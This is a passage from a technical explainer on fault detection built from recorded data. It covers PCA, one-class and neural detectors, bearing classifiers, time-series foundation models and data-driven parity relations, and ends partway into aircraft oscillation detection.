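Most plants have plenty of healthy data, meaning recordings made while no fault was present. A detector fitted to healthy data alone computes an anomaly score, which grows as new measurements depart from the recordings. It can react to a fault that nobody has seen before, but it cannot identify what the fault is, and it reacts just as strongly to a harmless change that the recordings don't include.

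A classifier must be trained on recordings of each fault, labeled by someone who knew what was wrong. It outputs one of those labels, usually with a probability for each, so it isolates faults as well as detecting them. If a fault is missing from the training data, an ordinary classifier still outputs one of the labels it was trained on, which may be "healthy".

Neither kind requires anyone to write equations. This matters most in large plants, because fitting a statistical model to hundreds of signals takes little more engineering work than fitting it to two. It also matters for machines whose symptoms are easier to record than to calculate. Vibrating bearings are the main example.

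### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of signals that vary together in healthy data. To fit it, an engineer subtracts each signal's average in that data and divides by its standard deviation, so that pressures and flows count equally. A program computes the covariance matrix of the scaled data and the matrix's eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. The engineer keeps the few directions with the largest variance as the columns of a matrix P and puts their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix Λ.

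For a new scaled sample x, the detector computes two statistics, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives in this form:

T² = xᵀPΛ⁻¹Pᵀx

SPE = xᵀ(I − PPᵀ)x

Here Pᵀx is the sample's position along the retained directions, and PPᵀx is the sample rebuilt from that position alone. T² (Hotelling's T-squared) measures how far the sample lies from the healthy average along the retained directions. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) is the squared distance between the sample and its rebuilt version, so it grows when signals stop moving together in the usual way. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using the two together.

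In the tank, the two signals are the pump input u and the level reading y. Suppose the recordings cover many settled operating points, with pump inputs that average 1.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. A healthy tank settles where the inflow of 0.5u equals the outflow of 0.1h, so every recorded reading is y = 5u plus sensor noise. PCA keeps the direction in which u and y rise together. The direction left over measures y − 5u, which in a healthy tank is only the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If z_u and z_y are the scaled signals, the statistics are very nearly

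T² = (z_u + z_y)²/4 and SPE = (z_y − z_u)²/2

The table shows their values with the controller running and the noise left out. Each limit is the value that 1% of healthy samples would exceed.

| Tank, after settling | u | y | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.0013) | y − 5u, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, set point 2 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.080 | −20 |
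| Sensor bias | 0.36 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0032 | +4 |
| Healthy, set point 15 | 3.00 | 15.0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

SPE detects both faults and T² detects neither, because each faulty tank has a pump input and a level that are each normal but don't normally occur together. In the last row there is no fault, but T² raises an alarm because the level is higher than any in the recordings.

In this PCA example, the bias stands out by four standard deviations, compared with one for the settled Kalman filter. Part of the gap comes from the random inflow in the Kalman example. With the same inflow, PCA's figure would be 2.9. The rest arises because the Kalman filter keeps correcting its estimate with the faulty sensor's own readings, whereas PCA checks the reading against the level that the pump input should eventually produce.

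That comparison fails while the tank is still settling. If an operator raises the pump input by 1, a healthy tank's level eventually rises by 5, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. After n steps, y − 5u is −5 × 0.9ⁿ. The size of this difference starts at 100 standard deviations and stays above three for 34 steps, so the healthy tank triggers false alarms throughout. Recordings of the settled tank contain its final levels but not this transition.

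Dynamic PCA addresses this by putting earlier samples into the same vector. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) defines the extended vector as z(k) = [x(k), x(k−1), …, x(k−d)] and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. If the tank's recordings include enough changes in pump input, the extended data contain the relation y(k) = 0.9y(k−1) + 0.5u(k−1), apart from noise. This is the same parity relation as before, with the same weakness that the settled bias shifts it by only 0.02. An engineer can run both versions and switch off the settled one after each change of input.

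PCA becomes more useful as the number of signals grows. *OperAItor*, the study of a simulated distillation column, uses PCA to monitor 42 signals, including controller outputs and 34 process measurements. It fits the PCA model to 3,040 samples, about 25 hours of simulated healthy running. The monitor confirms a fault after at least one statistic has exceeded its limit for three samples in a row.

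That monitor also ranks the signals by how much each contributes to T² and SPE, which gives an operator a place to start looking. This ranking is weaker than isolation. In the two-signal tank, u and y contribute equally to SPE whatever the fault, so the ranking cannot distinguish a leak from a biased sensor. PCA also cannot distinguish a leak from a neighbour drawing water. If the healthy recordings include many such draws, PCA will treat them as normal variation and miss leaks of a similar size.

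### One-class methods

PCA describes healthy behaviour with straight lines and flat planes. In a real tank, the outflow grows roughly with the square root of the level, so the steady-state relation between pump input and level is a curve. One-class methods can follow this curve because they fit a flexible boundary around the healthy data and treat anything outside it as anomalous.

*Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) describes the main versions. The one-class support vector machine uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two samples, to map the data into a high-dimensional space. In that space, it separates the healthy samples from the origin, which stands in for unrecorded anomalies. Support vector data description instead finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the healthy samples.

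The deep version of support vector data description trains a neural network φ, with weights W, to map healthy samples close to a fixed centre c. In its simpler form, training minimises the average distance to the centre,

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖²

and the anomaly score of a new sample is its own distance, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². *Audio-based Anomaly Detection in Industrial Machines* (2024) applies this to the sound of factory machines, where a recording has far too many values for an engineer to draw a boundary by hand.

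An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen signals and counts the splits needed to separate a sample from the rest. An unusual sample needs few splits, so a low count means a high anomaly score.

All of these methods output a score without an explanation. A one-class detector on the tank could learn the curve, but it would report the leak and the bias in the same way.

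### Forecasting networks and autoencoders

A forecasting detector predicts each reading from recent ones and scores the error. The parity relation does the same, but here the prediction comes from a network trained on healthy recordings. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average error on those recordings small. With several signals, the score at time t can be the sum of their absolute errors, e(t) = Σ |x̂_c(t) − x_c(t)|, where c runs over the signals. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), a well-known early example from JPL, forecasts spacecraft telemetry with LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next.

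An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle layer, trained on healthy data to reproduce its current input rather than forecast future values. Because the narrow layer can't hold all the information in the input, the network learns to keep the patterns that healthy samples share. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between input and output. PCA is the simplest case, with Pᵀx as the middle layer and SPE as the reconstruction error.

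The limit on what passes through a reconstruction detector matters because it helps keep the model from copying its input. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), a study of these detectors, notes that a linear model could in theory learn to do this. Its error would then be near zero for healthy and faulty data alike. Networks with more capacity can fail in similar ways.

### Choosing the threshold

With PCA, an engineer can calculate limits from statistical theory, using the F-distribution for T² and the chi-squared distribution for SPE. The theory assumes roughly normal data, but process data are often not normally distributed. In *OperAItor*, the theoretical 99% limit for T² was 42.1, but the 99th percentile of the healthy samples was 67.9, so the theoretical limit would have caused too many false alarms. The monitor uses the higher of the two. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) avoids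 assuming normality by fitting a smooth density curve to the healthy values of each statistic and using the curve's 99% point as the limit.

Neural networks have no theoretical limits of this kind, so engineers usually set the limit at a percentile of the scores on healthy data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) uses the 95th percentile of the training scores. That is reasonable for comparing methods but would be unusable in a plant, because a detector that checked the tank once a second with a 5% false alarm rate would raise 180 false alarms an hour.

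Setting the threshold at a stricter percentile takes more healthy data. Among 3,040 healthy samples, about 30 lie above the 99th percentile, which is enough to place it roughly. The 99.99th percentile, which matches the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier tank example, would have on average 0.3 samples above it, so its position would be a guess. The healthy data used to set the threshold should also be separate from the training data, because a flexible network reproduces its training recordings better than new ones, and a threshold based on the training recordings will be too low.

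### Classifiers for known faults

Researchers train most fault classifiers on bearing data. *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) cites estimates that bearings account for 40% to 90% of failures in rotating machinery. Bearings also illustrate how physics helps a learned detector and the limits of that help.

A rolling bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring and a set of balls or rollers between them. If the outer ring has a pit, every ball that passes over it causes a small impact. The impacts repeat at the frequency

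f = (n/2) × f_r × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, f_r the shaft's rotation frequency, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the ball centres, and φ the contact angle. For nine 8 mm balls on a 40 mm circle, with a contact angle of zero and a shaft turning 30 times a second, this gives 108 impacts per second. For a pit on the inner ring the minus sign becomes a plus, and the frequency is 162.

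The timing of the impacts is easy to calculate, but the rest of the signal is harder because each impact makes the surrounding structure ring at its own much higher frequencies, and what reaches the sensor depends on the housing, the mounting and noise from other parts. An engineer can recover the timing by extracting the envelope (outline) of the ringing and looking for a peak at 108 or 162 Hz in its spectrum. A learned classifier can use that peak as one of many inputs and learn from examples how the rest of the signal relates to faults.

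*Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses a typical set-up, cutting the vibration recordings of a public dataset from Case Western Reserve University into windows of 1,024 points, each overlapping the next by half. Each window has one of four labels: healthy, inner-ring fault, outer-ring fault or ball fault. The study trains a classifier on 80% of the windows and tests it on the rest. Other classifiers use a spectrum, or an image of how the spectrum changes over time, instead of the raw window. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input, suits such images because a fault pattern can appear anywhere in them.

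Published accuracies often exceed 99%. *FreqCondNorm* (2026) reports a finding by Wheat and colleagues that many widely cited accuracies are too high because the training and test data both include windows from the same run of the same bearing.

### Moving a detector to another machine

Labelled faults are scarce because few operators let a machine run until it breaks. Engineers can instead train a detector on bearings they damage on purpose in a test rig, but using that detector in the field is difficult because even healthy machines vibrate differently from one another.

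*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) describes two common ways to make up for this. Both change how the network converts a window into features, the internal numbers it uses to classify the window. One adds a training penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the two machines' features. The other trains a second network to predict which machine a window came from, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. With either method, a classifier trained on the rig's labels should also work on the field machine, whose recordings need no labels.

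If the field machine has only ever been healthy and the rig data are mostly faults, matching the two sets of features would push some healthy field recordings towards the rig's faults. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) reviews versions of this matching developed for machines that share only some of their fault types. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) also object, in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, that features specific to one speed or load may be what separates two similar faults.

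Their own model keeps that information. It combines the raw vibration, statistics such as how spiky the signal is, spectra, and a text description of the bearing and its operating conditions, and processes all of it with a language model of about three billion parameters. They trained it on ten public bearing datasets with five classes. When they mixed all ten and split the samples at random, it was 99.4% accurate. They then left out one dataset at a time, which is closer to installing the model on a new machine:

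| Test by Zou and colleagues | Accuracy in naming the fault |
|---|---|
| Random split of all ten datasets | 99.4% |
| Unseen dataset, no adaptation | 20% to 63%, and below 50% on nine of ten |
| Unseen dataset, after the larger round of fine-tuning | 57% to 100% |

The model's accuracy also depended on operating conditions. On one dataset, it was 88% accurate at a shaft speed of 20 turns per second, slower than any in its training data, but only 63% accurate at 65 turns per second, faster than any in its training data.

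The fine-tuning results are more encouraging, with accuracy on one dataset rising from 20% to 96%. The abstract gives the requirement as five labelled samples per class, but the procedure used five for each of up to three operating conditions, so up to 15 per class. That is still few, but they have to come from machines with each kind of fault, so fine-tuning reduces the need for labelled fault data without removing it.

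Without any adaptation, the model told healthy from faulty samples with 63% to 91% accuracy, and was worse at naming the fault. These accuracies are hard to judge because the proportion of faulty samples varies between datasets. In the mixed test it was about 71%, so a program that always answered "faulty" would have scored 71%.

### Pretrained time-series models

Zou and colleagues pretrained their model on bearings. Other groups have pretrained networks on time series from many fields, so that one model can forecast or reconstruct a series that was not in its training data. The best-known of these time-series foundation models include Chronos, TimesFM and MOMENT. Chronos converts values into tokens, as a language model does with text, and forecasts the tokens that follow. Such models are attractive for fault detection because a plant could use them without training anything (zero-shot use).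 The score would be the forecasting or reconstruction error, as with a network trained on the machine's own data.

In tests from 2026, zero-shot foundation models have mostly detected anomalies less well than simple methods. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied TimesFM to 11 days of data from a water-treatment testbed with 51 signals. Scoring by forecast error gave an F1 close to zero. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found, and its maximum is 1. The result was this low even though they chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a plant could not do in operation.

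TimesFM's forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but was nearly zero in between. TimesFM forecast each stretch from the previous 100 readings, so once all of those came from the anomaly, it forecast the anomaly accurately. The tank's parity relation missed the settled sensor bias for much the same reason, since both detectors compare new readings with recent ones that are already wrong. PCA compares every sample with one fixed description of healthy behaviour, and it reached an F1 of 0.833 on the same data as TimesFM. An isolation forest that used TimesFM's internal features as input reached 0.480.

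Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a further reason in *Normality Constraint Learning*. A pattern that signals a fault on one machine may be ordinary in another field, and a model pretrained on data from both will reproduce it well.

In *When Foundation Models are One-Liners* (2026), Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke found the same result across five families of foundation models, including TimesFM, Chronos and MOMENT, in various sizes. None performed significantly differently from two baselines that each take one line of code: the variance within a moving window and the squared difference between successive readings.

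Wen and Chen used three kinds of industrial data to compare pretrained models with small detectors fitted to the target data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Pretrained model, used as supplied | Fitted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines nearing failure | MOMENT, 0.731 | Isolation forest, 0.952 |
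| Sound of factory pumps | MOMENT, 0.550 | One-class support vector machine, 0.694 |
| Building electricity meters, artificial faults | TimesFM, 0.724 | Decision trees forecasting the load, 0.704 |

The pretrained model scored higher than the fitted models only on the electricity meters. Even there, it lost its lead on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to rare faults, where TimesFM scored 0.158 and the decision trees 0.164. The fitted models were also smaller and faster. On the engine data, a small autoencoder scored 0.957, took up 14 kilobytes and needed 0.3 milliseconds per window, compared with 138 megabytes and 13 milliseconds for MOMENT.

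Pretrained models do better when researchers adapt them. Zhou and colleagues left eight pretrained models unchanged but added a small trainable module, fitted to only five healthy samples, that shifts the models' internal features towards normal patterns. Scores rose by about 41% on average over ten datasets. On data from the water-treatment testbed, one small forecasting model went from 0.12 to 0.61 out of 1. But the starting scores were low, and even the best adapted model averaged only 0.34. *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* (Kim et al., 2026) also changes how pretrained models reconstruct a series, without retraining them, and reports better results than both deep-learning and statistical baselines over 40 datasets.

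Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues (2026), in *ChronosAD*, used Chronos only to extract features and trained a classifier on those features with labelled anomalies. It averaged an AUROC of 0.97 over 11 datasets, ahead of 11 rivals. The rivals were trained without labels, so the comparison shows little about the value of pretraining, and *ChronosAD* presents it as a preliminary study. The paper's ablation is more informative. Without the Chronos features, the same design's AUROC fell to 0.79.

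The clearest industrial success is in oil and gas drilling. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling* (2026) tested a newer version, Chronos-2, on hook load and torque, two signals that can warn of a stuck pipe. Chronos-2 had a higher F1 score than the small networks on both signals, although the size of the gain depended on the task.

The general models are poorly suited to bearings because their training collections lack high-frequency vibration data, according to *FreqCondNorm*. Some groups therefore pretrain on vibration data alone. *UniFault* (2025) used more than nine billion data points, and it also relies on fine-tuning with a few labelled examples from the target machine.

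A plant that already has recordings of healthy operation has little reason so far to start with a pretrained model. Wen and Chen recommend setting the required performance first, then choosing the cheapest detector that meets it.

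## When can a detector be built without a physical model?

Engineers can build a fault detector for a plant that has good recorded data but no equations describing its behavior. They often call such a detector "model-free", a term with several meanings that differ in how much the engineer still has to know about the plant.

### What "model-free" can mean

Often it means only that nobody wrote down physical equations beforehand. PCA, autoencoders and one-class methods are all model-free in this sense.

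Building a detector without a physical model can also mean that nobody worked out a model at any stage. The usual way to get a physics-based detector from recordings is to fit equations to the data, which control engineers call system identification, and then design a residual from those equations. Ding and colleagues showed in 2005 and 2009 that an engineer can skip the fitting step and compute parity relations directly from the data, which gives the same kind of residual that a model would have given. Jahn and Shardt, in *Modulation-Function-Based Data-Driven Design of Fault Detection Systems*, call this approach model-free, but they also describe system identification as "an implicit part" of it.

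In the strictest sense, "without a physical model" means that the detector assumes nothing about the system. No detector meets this standard, because a detector has to classify measurements that are not in its recordings. Any number of rules agree on everything recorded but disagree about the next measurement, so choosing between them requires an assumption. In the tank's PCA detector, T² raised an alarm at the unrecorded set point of 15 and SPE did not. T² assumes that the tank will stay within its recorded range, while SPE assumes that the level will remain five times the pump input outside that range too, and the recordings support both assumptions.

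Neural networks also need assumptions. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes their winning entry in a 2025 competition to diagnose faults in a car engine. The "key assumption" behind its autoencoder is that the network will reconstruct only healthy data well.

In practice, the important questions are which assumptions a detector makes and whether anyone can check them. For linear systems, theory answers these questions unusually precisely.

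### Reading the tank's equation off its data

Suppose the tank has no sensor noise and nobody knows its equation. An operator varies the pump input for three steps and records the level.

| Step k | Level y(k) | Pump input u(k) | Next level y(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.4 | 2.063 |

The task is to find weights a, b and c for which a·y(k) + b·u(k) + c·y(k+1) = 0 on every line. Only the proportions matter, so c can be −1. The second line then gives 2.3a = 2.07, so a = 0.9. The first gives 1.8 + b = 2.3, so b = 0.5. These values also fit the third line, since 0.9 × 2.07 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.063.

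The weights (0.9, 0.5, −1) are the tank's parity relation with its sign reversed. Each row of the table is a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points lie in one plane through the origin. The weights give the direction perpendicular to that plane.

If the operator leaves the pump at 0.4 and the level has settled at 2, every line of the table is (2, 0.4, 2), so the data span only one dimension. The correct weights still fit, but so do (1, 0, −1), which means that the level never changes, and (1, −5, 0), which means that the level is always five times the pump input. Another year of data at the same setting would not rule out the wrong weights. A detector that used (1, 0, −1) would raise an alarm at every change of set point.

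Settled recordings at other set points would not either. At a pump input of 0.6, the line is (3, 0.6, 3), which is just 1.5 times the old one.

The pump input does not strictly have to change, though. If the level starts at 3 with the pump at 0.4, the first two lines without noise are (3, 0.4, 2.9) and (2.9, 0.4, 2.81), which determine the weights exactly. With real noise the estimates would be poor, because the two levels differ by only 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05.

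### How much the input has to vary

In *A note on persistency of excitation*, Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved a general condition based on how persistently exciting the input is. An input is persistently exciting of order L if no fixed linear relation holds between every L successive values of it. To test this, an engineer makes each run of L successive values a column of a Hankel matrix and checks that the rows are linearly independent. A constant input has order 1, because each value equals the one before. A pure sine wave has order 2, because any value follows from the two before it. A random input has whatever order the engineer needs if it is long enough.

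Their main theorem, now known as the fundamental lemma, applies to linear systems whose equations do not change over time and whose inputs can steer them from any state to any other. Let n be the number of state variables, which is 1 for the tank. If the recorded input is persistently exciting of order L + n, then weighted sums of the recorded windows of length L produce every window of that length that the system can produce, and no others. A single recording that meets this condition can therefore replace the equations. Without noise, if no weighted sum of the recorded windows reproduces a new window, the system has changed.

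Willems and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the input has to be exciting to a higher order than the window length. For the tank and a window of two samples, the order is 3, and their formula gives a minimum of five exact samples. The three lines in the table were enough only because the calculation assumed that the next level depends solely on the current level and pump input.

Several later papers weaken this requirement. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) replaces n with the degree of the system matrix's minimal polynomial, which can be much smaller. For ten identical tanks, each with its own pump, the required order falls from L + 10 to L + 1. *A note on input signal generators* (2026) relaxes the condition further for systems with one input and one output. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (2021) shows how to design the input during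 the experiment so that the data become informative enough.

An engineer can also test the recording itself. *A behavioral approach to direct data-driven fault detection* (Markovsky, Muixí and colleagues) uses the condition that the matrix of recorded input and output windows has rank mL + n, where m is the number of inputs, L is the number of samples in each window and n is the order of the system. For the tank and windows of two samples, the rank should be 3. This test is exact, but even without a full physical model the engineer has to know m, n and the number of past steps on which the output depends.

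### Noise and feedback

When the data are noisy, no set of weights fits every line exactly. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* uses a singular value decomposition to sort the directions in the data by how much the data vary along them. The method assigns the mL + n directions with the most variation to the system and builds the residual from the rest. The paper proves that this residual is equivalent to a parity residual when the split is correct.

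If the split is poor, the detector raises more false alarms and misses more faults. The paper suggests checking for a poor split without a model by dividing the variance along the strongest direction assigned to noise by the variance along the weakest direction assigned to the system. The closer this ratio is to 1, the less meaningful the split is. The table below gives the ratio for a long recording of the tank with sensor noise of 0.05 and random variations in the pump input.

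| Standard deviation of the pump input | Ratio | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.90, 0.50, −1 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.89, 0.53, −1 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 0.72, 1.56, −1 |

With the weights in the last row, raising the pump input by only 0.2 would shift a healthy tank's residual by 0.21, more than three times the residual's noise. A longer recording would not correct these weights, because they are already the ones an unlimited recording would give.

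Data recorded under feedback can be ambiguous. Suppose a controller sets the pump by the rule u′ = −2y′, where u′ and y′ are deviations from the operating point. Every line of the recording then satisfies both the tank's equation and the controller's rule, and the data don't show which is which. If the engineer's program chose u′ + 2y′ = 0 as the parity relation, the residual would stay at zero while the tank leaked, because the controller would still follow its rule. *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (2025) makes the general point that data gathered under an insufficiently informative controller may not determine the system. Changing the set point during the recording, or adding a small random signal to the pump command, removes the ambiguity.

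Jahn and Shardt warn that the method will treat any disturbance during the recording as part of the process, so the data should be recorded without disturbances such as a neighbour drawing water. They tested the method in a simulation, sweeping the input through a range of frequencies for 45 seconds, and the resulting detector responded to both faults they introduced. They left the influence of noise and disturbances to future work.

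Although the data contain an equivalent model, *Direct identification of fault estimation filter for sensor faults* (2015) argues that fitting a model usually involves simplifications whose errors pass into the detector, and that building the detector directly from the data avoids these errors. Otherwise, the choice between the two approaches is largely a matter of convenience. In *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024), for example, the same formula describes the residual whether its matrices come from the system's equations or from past healthy data.

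### Nonlinear systems

The fundamental lemma covers linear systems, and most real systems are linear only near one operating point. For example, a tank's outflow is proportional to the square root of its level, so an outflow of 0.2 at level 2 becomes 0.4 at level 8. A linear relation fitted to small movements around level 2 has a slope of 0.05 and predicts an outflow of 0.5 at level 8.

A healthy tank at level 8 therefore loses 0.1 less water than the detector predicts. This shifts the residual as far as a leak of 0.1 would at level 2, but in the opposite direction. A tank at level 8 with a leak of 0.1 loses exactly the predicted 0.5, so its residual is zero. The detector would raise alarms for the healthy tank and miss the leak in the other.

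An engineer can fit a separate relation for each operating range or train a neural network on all of them. Both approaches need recordings from every range, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of relevant conditions. If level, water temperature, pump wear and outlet pressure each need ten values, there are 10,000 combinations. A real plant operates in only some of them, but the engineer has to know which. Coursey and colleagues trained their autoencoder on two healthy driving cycles, and its false-alarm rate averaged zero on the cycles supplied by the competition and 53% on a city cycle.

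### Naming the fault

Healthy data can be enough to detect a fault but not to isolate it, that is, to identify which fault occurred. A leak and a weak pump shift the tank's residual in the same way, and a healthy recording contains neither fault, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Isolation requires labelled recordings of faults or knowledge of how the system's components are connected.

The prior knowledge needed can be small. *Data-Driven Fault Isolation in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) uses only healthy data but assumes that each fault is in a known sensor or actuator. An actuator fault then affects the system in the same way as that actuator's command, and the outputs' response to commands can be learned from the healthy data. A sensor fault adds to that sensor's reading. The method uses these facts to compute the set of residuals that each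 possible fault can produce. When a residual departs from zero, the method measures its angle to each set and identifies the fault whose set is at the smallest angle.

In a test on a simulated system with one input and three outputs, the method used 1,000 noisy healthy samples and named the right fault 91% of the time on average. Some faults cannot be told apart even without noise. In one test, an actuator fault that shrank by 5% at each step looked exactly like a fault in the second sensor. An engineer can find such overlaps in advance from the healthy data alone. The method needs at least two outputs, so it does not apply to the tank with one level sensor. It also does not cover a leak, which is neither a sensor nor an actuator fault.

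Markovsky and colleagues build a detector from recordings of healthy and faulty behaviour. They simulated three masses connected by springs and took 100 samples from the healthy system and 100 from the same system with one spring 5% stiffer. The detector computes how far new data lie from each recorded behaviour and chooses the closer one. It needs no threshold, but it does need a recording of each fault. Data from an unrecorded fault may lie closer to the healthy behaviour than to any recorded faulty one, in which case the detector would miss the fault.

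Coursey and colleagues needed both kinds of information. They used a structural analysis of the engine's partial model to find which signals should predict which others, and trained four small networks to make those predictions. In theory, the pattern of the networks' errors separates all four faults, but with noisy data it did not do so consistently, so they trained a classifier on the errors from labelled faulty cycles. The classifier gave the correct fault an average probability of 74% on cycles that included its training data, and 66% on the new city cycle. For a 4 mm leak, it gave the leak and a faulty air-flow sensor 34% each.

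### Conditions to check

Whether a detector built from recordings alone will do for a particular machine depends on six conditions.

- Excitation: the inputs should have varied during the recording, and not only because a controller was reacting to the outputs. For a nearly linear system, the rank test and the variance ratio check this.
- Coverage of operating modes: the recordings should include start-up, shutdown, part load and every season or product that the machine will meet.
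- Availability of faults: isolation needs labelled faults or knowledge of the structure. Detection doesn't, but without faults nobody can measure how many the detector misses.
- Stability of the system over time: if limescale narrows the tank's outlet until the coefficient is 0.92 instead of 0.9, a leak of 0.1 at level 2 shifts the residual by only −0.06. Refitting the detector every month fixes this, but it also teaches the detector to accept a leak that grows slowly.
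- Cost of a miss: if a detector catches 30 out of 30 recorded faults, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss.
- Time allowed for detection: any wait for repeated evidence has to fit within it. Coursey and colleagues' detector raised an alarm only when it had flagged 80% of the last seven seconds, and it caught the 4 mm leak only in the last 14% of the faulty period.

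The last two conditions depend on what the machine is for, so the same detector can be adequate in one plant and unacceptable in another.

### A fleet of pumps

Suppose a water company runs 200 identical pumps at one fixed speed, each with a standby. The fixed speed matters less than it did for the tank, because the detector looks for a pit in a bearing, and the shaft's rotation provides excitation by rolling the balls over the pit on every turn.

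If each pump develops a bearing fault once in five years, the company sees 40 a year. If a mechanic records what was wrong each time, the company will have 300 labelled faults in seven and a half years, a collection few single plants could match. Bearing damage of this kind usually develops slowly enough that waiting an hour for repeated evidence does no harm. A missed fault leads to a repair and a switch to the standby pump.

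The company can also pool its recordings. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves that several recordings of a linear system can together determine its behaviour if they are collectively exciting, even when some samples are missing. For the tank, one settled line, (2, 0.4, 2), and one line from a tank still settling, (3, 0.4, 2.9), determine the behaviour together, but neither does alone.

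The proof assumes that every recording comes from the same system, but even "identical" pumps differ slightly. Each pump probably needs its own vibration baseline, and the pooled faults can then be used to interpret departures from it. If the company later installs variable-speed drives, its recordings will no longer cover how the pumps run. If one of these pumps were the only cooling for a chemical reactor, the same recordings would be much weaker support for the detector, because a missed fault would do far more harm.

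### A new aircraft's flight controls

A new aircraft has no flight recordings before its first flight. Its designers can generate data in a simulator, but the simulator runs on their equations, so a detector trained on its output still depends on a physical model.

Test flights supply real data, but excitation is difficult. Sheikhi and colleagues note that the data condition is easy to guarantee when the system runs without feedback, but an aircraft that is unstable without its controller cannot fly that way. Test pilots can instead add small test signals to the commands. *Direct identification of fault estimation filter for sensor faults* demonstrated a direct design on an unstable aircraft in simulation, so the approach is possible in principle.

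Coverage is harder to achieve because the aircraft's response changes with speed, altitude, weight and flap setting, and test crews approach the extreme combinations, such as a near-stall with ice on the wings, rarely and with great care. A false alarm or a missed fault could also do the most harm in those conditions.

There are no recorded faults either. Sheikhi and colleagues' method could in principle isolate sensor and actuator faults without such records, but it assumes that a fault adds something to a signal, whereas a damaged control surface changes the aircraft's equations.

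Time is the most restrictive condition. If a faulty sensor misled the controller and the error in the aircraft's pitch angle doubled every second, an error of half a degree would grow to 64 degrees in the seven seconds that the engine detector's filter needs.

Doing without a physical model would also gain little here, because the designers already have the equations they used to design the controller. As the aircraft type spends more years in service, its recordings will cover more conditions and perhaps some faults, but they will not lengthen the time available or make a missed fault less serious.

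## What do aircraft, cars and industrial plants use?

Airbus uses its existing equations for the A380's flight controls to detect a fault that would otherwise require a heavier aircraft. Cars and process plants rely mostly on simpler checks. Learned detectors are used mostly where a person reviews the alarm before any action is taken, although a neural network in a 2004 sports car is an exception.

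### Airliners

Most fault detection on airliners relies on hardware redundancy, with the flight control computer voting among several sensors. This is standard practice and fits the existing certification process, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, in its *Final Report Summary* on ADDSAFE, a European research project on aircraft faults that ran from 2009 to 2012. Voting fails if two of three sensors go wrong together, so manufacturers must show that this is extremely improbable.

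Duplicate sensors help less when the fault is in the machinery that moves the control surfaces, the hinged panels such as ailerons, elevators and rudders. If an aileron oscillated, its sensors would all agree, like the level sensors on the leaking tank, and the vote would not show whether the flight control computer had commanded the movement.

A faulty electronic component can cause such an oscillation by injecting a sine wave into the loop between the computer and the surface. Engineers call this an oscillatory failure case. In a "liquid" failure, the sine wave adds to the normal signals, so the surface still follows commands while it shakes. In a "solid" failure, the sine wave replaces the normal signals, and the surface no longer responds to commands.

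The shaking loads the aircraft's structure. If the aircraft can't detect and stop an oscillation of a given size in time, its designers have to include that oscillation in their load calculations. They may then have to strengthen the structure, which adds weight.

The load calculations also set the detection deadline, which is measured in oscillation periods. Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) explain in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* that the number of periods depends on the surface and the aircraft. A three-period deadline would give the detector three seconds at 1 Hz but only 0.3 seconds at 10 Hz. Faster oscillations matter little because the actuator, the hydraulic device that moves the surface, cannot follow them.

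### How the A380 detects an oscillation

The A380's flight control computer predicts where each surface should be. The prediction comes from an equation for the speed of the actuator's rod:

speed = V₀ √[(ΔP − (F_aero + F_damp)/S) / ΔP_ref]

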